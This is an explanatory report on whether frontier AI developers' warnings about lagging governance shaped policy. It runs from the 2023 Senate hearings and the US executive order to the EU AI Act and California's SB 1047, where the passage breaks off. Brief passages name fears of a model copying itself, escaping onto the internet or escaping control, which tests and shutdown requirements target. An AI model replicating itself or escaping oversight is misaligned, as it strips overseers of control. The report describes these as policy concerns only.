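# Frontier AI developers' warnings that governance is lagging, and their effect on policy

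## What counts as a warning that governance is lagging, and what would show that it changed policy?

Frontier developers are companies whose AI models are among the most capable, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 their leaders have said publicly that laws and oversight bodies are not keeping up with what the companies build, and they have often proposed what governments should do. Some governments have since passed laws on frontier AI, and others have declined to. People disagree about how much the companies' statements influenced either outcome.

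*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a recent example. Amodei compares the speed of legislatures to that of Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree, and the speed of AI to that of the two hobbits trying to rouse him to defend his forest. He grants that governments often have good reasons to be slow, since they hold grave powers and should not use them hastily. He welcomes the steps that policymakers had begun to take, but worries that they are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. He offers no calculation for this figure, so it is better read as a judgement than as a measurement.

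### Danger, coverage and speed

The essay makes three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that AI is dangerous. Amodei writes that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks already visible, and that serious risks from AI systems acting on their own may come soon after. The second is that existing rules do not cover the danger. His example is an AI that pieces together the private life of every citizen from widely available data, an ability "not contemplated by current civil liberties law". The third is that governments write new rules too slowly. He argues that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

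A warning here means a public statement by a frontier developer or its leader that law or oversight is falling behind AI capabilities. The statement can be about what the rules cover or how quickly they adapt, but a claim that AI is dangerous is not enough by itself. An executive who says only that AI could help someone build a biological weapon may think existing law is adequate.

The distinction matters because each claim can be true without the others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies already answer to tort, contract and criminal law. Some experts expect liability to play a key part in protecting victims, but others doubt that it can, because harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether there is a gap in the law. Even if they agree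 on that, they can disagree about speed if one of them thinks a legislature could close the gap in a single session. The claims also rest on different evidence. Tests on models bear on danger, the text of statutes on coverage, and a comparison of dates on speed.

"Lagging" does not always mean "too lax". Amodei also complains that drug regulators, who typically take seven to eight years over a candidate, will become backlogged when AI multiplies the number of candidates. This is also a claim that rules are outdated, but he wants faster approval of medicines, which has little to do with oversight of AI developers.

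### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The idea that society struggles to control new technology in time is much older than the current AI companies. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave it its best-known form in 1980. He argued that people can easily steer a technology while it is young, but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Part of the reason is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that groups with an interest in keeping the technology grow up around it and resist control. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up.

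Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem they call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

Amodei cites Collingridge to explain why Anthropic did not press for stricter rules in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He says Anthropic had met the problem in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, where a rigid list can leave out some of the largest risks while requirements that matter very little take 95% of the compliance effort. The company therefore backed laws that would make developers disclose more, to "preserve optionality". This sounds like one of Collingridge's remedies, keeping options open, but he meant that society should have several technologies to choose from so that it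 would not depend on any one of them. Disclosure eases the shortage of knowledge but does much less to stop a technology from becoming entrenched in the meantime.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), drawing on earlier legal scholarship, defines the "pacing problem" as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The result can be an obsolete rule or no rule at all. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They give the example of some current rules that decide which models need risk management by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, so a model below the threshold may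 be more capable than the people who set the threshold expected.

The dilemma and the pacing problem are separate problems with different remedies. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would have no pacing problem, but it might still not know what the law should say. Even with perfect foresight, a regulator might wait years for the power to act.

History gives some reason to doubt the most pessimistic version of either. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control often lags and then catches up. Industrial democracies reduced many kinds of pollution, and civil aviation became very safe. The article even counts civilian nuclear power, one of Collingridge's main cases, as a success in managing risk. But catching up is enough only if no collapse or irreversible change happens first.

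Frontier AI only partly fits this record. Aviation and nuclear power were manageable partly because technically competent organisations ran standardised designs or a small number of plants. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But the article lists diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities among the hardest things to regulate, which fairly describes general-purpose AI. A lag alone therefore proves little, and someone who warns of one also has to argue that serious harm could occur before the law catches up, or that nobody could undo it afterwards.

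### What governments can do

The tools on offer run from promises to prohibitions. The table orders them by how much they constrain a developer.

| Tool | What the developer has to do | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Keep a public promise that no court or agency can enforce as a regulation | The developer alone |
| Transparency duty | Publish safety procedures and report serious incidents | The developer alone, though the state can punish silence |
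| Audit | Let an outsider check whether its conduct matches its procedures | The developer, under whatever pressure a bad report creates |
| Mandatory testing | Put the model through tests that the law requires | The developer, unless the law adds a power to block release |
| Licensing | Get government permission before it trains or releases a covered model | The government, by withholding permission |
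| Limit on training | Stay under a ceiling on computing power or capability, or stop | The law itself, before the model exists |

Voluntary commitments are the most common kind of measure. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a developer plans to manage risk as its models improve. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, mainly requires transparency. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory testing and a government power to block models, similar to aviation safety regulation.

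That combination comes close to licensing, except that a company can release a model unless an official objects, rather than having to wait for approval. If the agency is slow, a blocking power leaves the public exposed to the risk, while a licence delays the company. The choice between them therefore depends a good deal on how seriously one takes the pacing problem.

The order is only approximate. A transparency law with heavy fines may constrain a company more than a licence that officials grant on request, and an audit does little to constrain a company that picks the auditor and writes the standard.

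### What governments might do in response to a warning

Policy effects also vary in strength. The weakest is attention, when ministers mention the issue, committees hold hearings, and newspapers cover it. The next is access, when officials invite the company in and listen to it. Stronger effects are voluntary deals between governments and companies, then the text of a bill, then an enacted law. Enforcement is the strongest, because a law that no agency applies may change nobody's conduct.

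A warning can reach a low rung of the ladder and go no further. Attention and access are easy for a government to give, so they are weak evidence that anything has changed. A voluntary deal is harder to interpret, because it may lead to a law or take the place of one. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management in AI was still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to turn some practices into legal requirements. That would place most of the world no higher than the middle of the ladder.

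The rung also doesn't measure the strength of the policy tool. An enacted transparency law is near the top of the ladder, but it constrains developers less than any other tool except voluntary commitments. A warning that calls for licensing and leads to a transparency law has produced much weaker legislation than its author asked for.

Some effects do not appear on the ladder. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, points out that groups can exert influence when officials set the agenda, make a decision or carry it out. If lobbies shaped a bill before it was published, a researcher who sees hardly any lobbying as it passes may wrongly conclude that they were weak. A company that persuades a legislator to drop a bill has also had a large effect, even though no new law results.

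### Three ways to study influence

Dür adopts a definition of influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens, so a match between the two is not enough to show influence. He reviews three methods that political scientists use to detect it.

Preference attainment compares the outcome with what the actor wanted. In one version, researchers place positions on a scale and calculate

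success = |P − S| − |P − F|,

where P is the group's ideal policy, S the government's starting position and F the final one. Suppose that strictness runs from 0 (no law) to 10, that a company would like a 1, that the first draft is an 8 and that the final law is a 5. The company started 7 points from its ideal and ended 4 away, so it scores +3.

The method works even when all the lobbying is secret, and it suits large numbers of cases. According to *studying preference attainment using spatial models*, research on lobbying has largely converged on it, with little discussion of its limits. Its main weakness is that it does not separate the company's influence from other causes that pushed the outcome the same way, so Dür expects it to overestimate influence.

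The answer also depends on the baseline. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that assessments of success differ depending on whether researchers consider the reversion point, the policy that applies if lawmakers agree on nothing. In the example above, that point is 0, which is 1 away from the company's ideal, so the company scores −3 when measured from there. Although it softened the bill, it would still have preferred no bill.

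The method also requires knowing what the actor really wants. Dür notes that researchers often learn only the actor's stated position, which may be strategic. This problem applies to published warnings, which are stated positions.

Process tracing reconstructs the steps by which a group may have influenced a decision. Researchers establish what the group wanted, what it did, whom it reached, how officials responded, whether the decision reflected its ideas and whether the group was satisfied. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of large companies, and the Single European Act of the 1980s. Cowles argued that the group had helped to get the Act passed, citing its access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in the decisions, and the timing. Evidence for some steps is usually missing. If the decisive conversation took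 place in private, a strict researcher will conclude that there was no influence, so Dür expects this method to underestimate influence.

The remaining method is to survey groups about their own influence or each other's, or to ask outside experts. Surveys are cheap and can cover every channel of influence at once, but they measure a group's reputation for influence. Respondents also have reasons to answer inaccurately. An association may exaggerate its importance to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür notes that in EU trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists complain about each other's influence.

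A company can get the law it asked for without having influenced it. Suppose an AI system fails in a hospital and polls show that four in five voters favour rules. In January, a legislator drafts a bill that requires incident reports, protects whistleblowers and fines companies that hide failures. An AI company's staff hear what is in the draft, and in March the company publishes a warning that asks for the same measures. Parliament passes the bill unchanged in October. Preference attainment is complete, but the company had no influence on the law. The date on the draft would show that the bill came before the warning. Interviews might not, since the legislator thanks the company for its support and the company tells its investors that it led the way.

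A company may also lose on every point it argued for and still have influenced policy, if it prevented an outcome it would have liked even less.

Dür recommends combining methods because one tends to overestimate influence and another to underestimate it, though he has no general answer for what to do when they disagree. Looking at groups that asked for nothing is a useful check. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) draws on a survey of interest-group leaders in eight European polities and includes organisations that lobby little or not at all. If such groups often get what they want, a company's success after a warning is weaker evidence that the warning changed policy.

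Good evidence that a warning changed policy would therefore be a provision that appears in no draft before the warning, a record of officials taking that provision from the company, and no sign that others were already advancing it.

Public opinion makes that last condition hard to meet. Dür treats opinion as a rival explanation that researchers have to control for, but he also counts campaigns to shift it as a channel of influence. A warning has had an effect if it alarms voters who then press legislators, but it may have had none if those voters were already alarmed. Amodei's essay is consistent with both readings. He attributes policymakers' new openness to evidence of AI's risks, early experience of its economic effects and a public backlash, and does not list the companies' warnings among the causes. But he later describes public concern as a response to AI leaders being open about the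 risks.

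## What did developers ask for in 2023, and what did governments do?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring American politicians wanted to know what to do about it. On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by software in a clone of his voice.

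The official record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that the senators already believed they were late. Before Altman spoke, Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and had to act on AI before the harms arrived. Richard Durbin, the chair of the full committee, said that Congress was not designed for rapid technological change and that the Senate existed to slow things down. Lindsey Graham and Chris Coons also brought up social media. Altman therefore had little need to persuade the senators that the law was lagging, but he could influence their idea of the remedy.

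### Altman's licensing agency

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three reforms. Altman asked for a new agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, with specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Third, he wanted auditors independent of both the company and the agency to judge whether a model met the standards.

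Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models such a law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set was the amount of computing power used for a model, though it would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents. Startups, individual researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. His proposal would therefore have placed little burden on OpenAI in 2023, but it would also have spared its smaller competitors.

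Others made requests similar to Altman's. Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor and frequent critic of AI companies, wanted a safety review like the one American regulators use for new drugs, and a monitoring agency that could recall products. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, which requires a licence to generate in the United States. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who backed a federal AI agency.

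Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed, arguing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Graham pressed her, she said she did not think the country needed a new agency, but that some tools might need a licence.

The hearing gives unusually direct evidence that developers gain access to policymakers by issuing warnings. Blumenthal told Altman that the committee had invited him because he had been constructive in calling attention to AI's pitfalls as well as its promise. Legislation was harder to get. Fortune (2023) reported at the time that there was no immediate sign of sweeping new rules from Congress. That September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published an outline for a law that would create an independent body to license advanced models, but Congress did not enact it.

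IBM got the outcome it preferred on the agency, and OpenAI did not. This does not show that IBM had more influence, because inaction is Congress's default. Coons pointed out at the hearing that Congress had also failed to pass a data privacy law, although the industry had been asking for one.

### An agency for the world, and a sentence about extinction

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever took the idea further in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields. To oversee such systems, they proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would cover any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test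 for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model.

The founders also suggested that the leading projects might agree, with the new body's backing, to limit how fast AI capability grew each year. This is an early proposal for pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability gains so that safety work and oversight can keep up. They suggested working toward the agency by having companies voluntarily adopt some of its requirements first and individual countries then impose them. They opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for models below the threshold and judged the risks of existing systems similar to those of other internet technologies. At the time, OpenAI was also lobbying in Brussels for a lighter version of the EU's AI Act.

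António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts. Carnegie expected several institutions to each handle part of the problem, which proved the better forecast. By October 2026, no international body had the power to inspect a frontier developer or restrict its models.

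The most famous text of that spring asked for much less. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mustafa Suleyman, then at Inflection AI, and Emad Mostaque, then at Stability AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, a Google senior vice president and two co-founders of xAI also signed. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* says that it confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, noted that Meta's executives had not signed.

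The sentence by itself is a claim about danger, not a warning that governance is lagging, and it leaves open who should act and how. That vagueness helped it attract signatures from people who disagreed about policy, but it also makes the statement's effects hard to assess, since almost any later measure could count as a response. Many signatories had no company to promote, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in the field.

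### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

Amodei gave the Senate a more specific warning on 25 July 2023. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) treats an AI system's power as the product of the number of chips that train it, the speed of the chips and the efficiency of the algorithms. By his estimates, the number of chips grew two to five times a year, chip speed doubled every one to two years and algorithmic efficiency roughly doubled each year. Together, these rates imply growth of about 6 to 20 times a year, or 32 to 8,000 times over two to three years. That range is far too wide to predict what a model could do by then, but even the low end supports his point that lawmakers should write policy for the technology that will exist in two or three years.

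Amodei's main concern was biology. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could supply the steps in making a biological weapon that a person cannot learn from Google or a textbook. They found that models could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that within two to three years there was a substantial risk that AI could fill in all of them without safeguards. Because of the study's subject, he described it only in outline and offered senators private briefings, so the public could not check the finding on which his extrapolation depended.

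The two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. But in his June 2026 essay, Amodei still described serious biological risk as something that might come soon. The forecast looks somewhat early, but the absence of an attack cannot refute it because it included a condition about safeguards.

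He made three recommendations. First, the United States should secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to finished models on company servers, and companies such as his own should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. Second, new models should have to pass safety tests at regular points during training and again before release. Third, the government should fund research on measurement, because the science of testing AI was at an early stage. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, oversee the process.

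The testing proposal was strict. Amodei told the senators that it might substantially slow AI development and that this "may be a necessary outcome". That is hard to reconcile with his later explanation, in the 2026 essay, of why Anthropic held back from stricter rules at the time. The two accounts are partly compatible if Anthropic favoured strict rules in principle but thought the tests too immature to write into law. Still, a senator listening in July 2023 would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic wanted a law requiring models to pass tests before release.

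Senators took Amodei's forecast seriously. Reuters reported that members of both parties expressed alarm about a biological attack. Blumenthal called for a new agency and repeated the timeline, telling the witnesses that "a number of you" had put the gravest biological dangers two years away (The Washington Times, 2023). Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified beside Amodei (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Because the senators heard a similar message from these scientists, who had no frontier model to sell, Amodei's contribution is hard to isolate.

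### The White House asks for promises

By then the White House had already acted. On 21 July President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a set of voluntary commitments. The fact sheet, which survives in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight. The companies would

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts;
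- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a model;
- make it easy for outsiders to report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks;
- publish their systems' capabilities and limits;
- prioritise research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
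- build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

This was close to the voluntary first step that OpenAI's founders had proposed in May, but far less than the licences Altman wanted or the tests Amodei would request four days later. Amodei told the Senate that legislation could go further by making the tests mandatory and requiring models to pass them.

The promises also overlapped with some companies' existing practices. In May Altman had told senators that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release, with outside experts involved. The law firm WilmerHale's note *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) says that many AI companies already practised red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Asking companies to promise what they already do changes little at first, although a public promise makes it more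 embarrassing for them to stop.

The order of events suggests that the White House was not simply reacting to the companies' warnings. The administration had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in 2022. In early May 2023, before Altman testified, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress that the companies were responsible for the safety of their products. That summer, Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, and Biden met researchers in San Francisco. The commitments on bias and privacy reflected their concerns and had little to do with extinction or biological weapons. The companies also had direct access to the White House, which held a second meeting at their request, on cybersecurity threats and best practices.

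Eight more companies joined in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said an executive order was on the way.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It covers many subjects, but section 4.2 is the most relevant to frontier developers (Federal Register, 2023). Under that section, the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from any company developing, or planning to develop, a powerful "dual-use" model, meaning one with both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous uses. The company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights, how it protected them and what its red-team tests had found.

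Until the Secretary set better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. No model on the market was thought to have used that many. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would need about eleven and a half days to train a model at the main threshold.

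The order's legal basis explains much of its content. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct parts of industry for national defence. A related rule would require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Biden told Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* that this rule relied on emergency economic powers and an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. These powers let him collect information without waiting for Congress, but a licensing agency of the kind Altman wanted would have needed a statute.

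Parts of the order resemble what the companies had requested. It used a computing threshold, which Altman had called the easiest option. Until NIST wrote its own guidance, companies had to report tests on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on influencing events and on whether a model could replicate itself. Altman had mentioned three of these subjects at his hearing, and Amodei had raised biology, cybersecurity and the danger of a system escaping control. In 2023, mainly specialists worried about self-replication, so the list probably came from people close to the testing of frontier models, though not necessarily from developers' employees. Amodei had, for example, named the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, as already working on tests for escape.

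The companies got less than they had asked for on the central point. Under section 4.2, developers had to report a model's poor test results to the government, but they did not have to pass the tests or wait for permission to release the model. This was closer to Blumenthal's suggestion in May, before any witness spoke, that the law should make AI companies test their systems and disclose known risks.

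Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, gave the Associated Press an account of what had moved the president. Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard how a program could clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. He had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film at Camp David in which the villain is a rogue AI, and Reed said the film gave Biden more to worry about. In the same months Biden questioned technology executives, scientists and civil society groups. Reed was promoting the order, and a vivid story about a film suits that purpose better than a list of meetings. But his account suggests that Biden was reacting to things he could see and hear for himself, and that the companies were one source of advice among several.

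### Bletchley and the safety institutes

The link between a warning and a government decision is easier to trace in Britain. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street on 24 May 2023. When the extinction statement appeared the following week, he said publicly that the government was looking at it very carefully. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October, days before the summit, he quoted the statement in full.

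Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. Neither Altman nor Amodei had recommended this approach to the Senate. This is the Collingridge dilemma again, with ignorance as the reason to wait. But Sunak also said that companies should not mark their own homework, and he announced an AI Safety Institute to examine their models. The extinction statement had helped put the subject on his agenda, but it included no remedy, so he was free to choose a mild one.

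Even in Britain, the government began some of the work before the warnings. In April 2023, a month before the Downing Street meeting, it announced £100 million for an expert taskforce on the most capable models. The new institute grew out of that taskforce.

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration imposed no binding duties. A smaller group of governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing models before and after release. The summit also commissioned a scientific assessment led by Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report.

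OpenAI had proposed an inspectorate in May, but the summit produced only a forum for discussion. However, the proposal was for systems far more capable than those of 2023, and its first step was voluntary. A defender of OpenAI could therefore say that events were following its plan, in which case national requirements should have come next.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute during the summit and placed it inside NIST, the agency Amodei had suggested. Anthropic had been arguing for more investment in NIST, and his testimony linked to its proposal. This was the closest any result of 2023 came to a specific request by a frontier developer. It does not prove that Anthropic influenced the decision, since NIST had published a framework for managing AI risk in January 2023 and was the obvious place for such work. The institute lacked the enforcement power that Amodei wanted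 for the tests. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine major new models before and after release, but no law required developers to agree.

### What lasted

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order the same day, in an order that rescinded many of his predecessor's actions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, on "removing barriers" to AI. A later Trump order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), cites it as part of a policy of American leadership and dominance in AI. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it, so the duty to report ended when Trump revoked Biden's order, less than fifteen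 months after it began.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would still test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but would also assess foreign rivals' systems and oppose what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. Britain had renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute that February and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Both governments kept staff who could examine frontier models, though the United States no longer required developers to report on them.

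The voluntary commitments were unenforceable, so no one had to revoke them. The companies had said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

The licensing agency Altman proposed was never created, and he stopped asking for it. Fortune (2025) reported that he returned to the Senate two years later to request regulation that "does not slow us down". In June 2026 Trump signed an order that revived some of the tasks in Biden's order, including early government access to advanced models, this time on a voluntary basis. The order also forbids federal agencies to require licences or advance clearance for AI products, according to Defense One (2026).

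## How did the companies act when binding rules were drafted in Brussels and California?

A company risks little by asking for regulation at a Senate hearing, because nobody has yet written the rules that will apply to it. In Brussels, and later in California, legislators had drafted specific rules, and the companies had to decide which ones they could accept.

### OpenAI's paper to EU officials

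The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, classified AI systems by use. Systems for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or grading students, counted as high-risk, and their providers would have to meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because one customer might use a model to write limericks and another might use it to screen job applicants. In 2022 EU legislators considered treating such models as high-risk regardless of use.

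OpenAI lobbied the EU to weaken its draft AI rules. Perrigo (2023) published the evidence in TIME that June, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, after obtaining it through freedom of information requests. OpenAI staff met Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page paper in September. The company argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work, saying that a separate duty to label AI content would be enough. It also wanted exemptions for minor uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions for a person to edit.

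On 14 June 2023, Parliament approved a text that met all three requests. This was its position for negotiations with the member states, which lasted until December, although Perrigo calls it the final text. The resulting Act is also close to what OpenAI wanted. It does not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default, relies on labelling for AI-generated content, and exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks in sensitive fields.

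"They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. She was largely right, but the paper is much better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of its influence on the outcome. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same approach, and sorting systems by use was the Commission's own idea.

OpenAI replied that it had written the paper at the request of policymakers, that the Act had since changed substantially, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. OpenAI sent the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licensing, so the paper alone does not show that the company asked for strict rules in public while opposing them in private.

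Altman's remarks in May 2023 are more awkward for the company. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that eight days after his Senate testimony, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. DW (2023) quotes him as saying the draft "would be overregulating, but we have heard it's going to get pulled back." Thierry Breton, the EU's industry chief, and other lawmakers criticised him, according to *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* (Mukherjee and Coulter). Two days after the threat, Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

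In Altman's defense, he had asked Washington to license only models above a high threshold, which is a different proposal from a law covering every general-purpose model. But Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures to politicians and objected as soon as anyone suggested making those measures the legal minimum.

The Decoder (2023) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, thought Altman was trying to push his agenda in individual countries and would not change the general direction in Brussels. Six months later, pressure from national governments on behalf of other companies nearly changed that direction.

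### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the fight over foundation models

By autumn 2023 the dispute had moved to "foundation models", the EU's term at the time for powerful models, trained on large amounts of data, that others build on. Parliament and Spain, which then chaired the member states' side, proposed tiered rules. Every developer would have some duties, and according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, developers of "high-impact" models would also have to let testers attack a model before release and auditors examine it afterwards.

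At a technical meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any such rules. Parliament's representatives reportedly walked out two hours early, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The three governments wanted model developers to regulate themselves and the law to bind only companies that used models for high-risk purposes. Fortune (2023) pointed out that this would cover the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model behind it. Negotiators were still deadlocked on 27 November, nine days before the final round began.

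Observers at the time attributed the change to two European companies, the French developer Mistral, then seven months old, and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Both opposed rules for the models themselves, arguing that heavy regulation would leave Europe dependent on American and Chinese companies. Neither had asked for licensing, so they were not reversing a public position. But Mistral's lobbyist, Cédric O, was reversing his own, having said in 2022, as France's minister for digital affairs, that "we need more regulation".

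Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks lobbying, describes these companies' access to government. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a cabinet retreat. Mistral, which had 22 employees, was invited to dinner with President Macron, as was Stanislas Polu, who had founded another French AI company. Polu wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next.

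Polu's post is the kind of evidence used in process tracing, although he was boasting and did not name the measure. The governments also had their own reasons, as both wanted a national AI champion. In April 2023, before most of these meetings, an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry had recommended raising the ministry's profile in AI. The companies may have supplied arguments to ministers who were already looking for them.

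After 36 hours of talks in December, the two sides compromised. Corporate Europe Observatory considers the result a victory for the industry, because negotiators deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations, such as checks on fundamental rights. But the three governments did not get self-regulation either. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy, with some relief for open-source models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

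Mistral's Arthur Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable". It suited his company particularly well because GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold at the time, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The group also repeats a suspicion that Mistral had done the "dirty work" of Microsoft, which invested €15 million in it two months later. The outcome only partly fits that suspicion. Lighter rules for all models helped the American companies too, but the heaviest remaining duties fell on OpenAI, Microsoft's main partner. Those duties resembled what Altman had recommended in Washington, but did not include a licensing requirement.

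### What SB 1047 required

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the extinction statement Altman and Amodei had signed.

The version that legislators sent to the governor, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to

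- protect it against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut it down promptly, along with every copy under the developer's control;
- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version and follow it.

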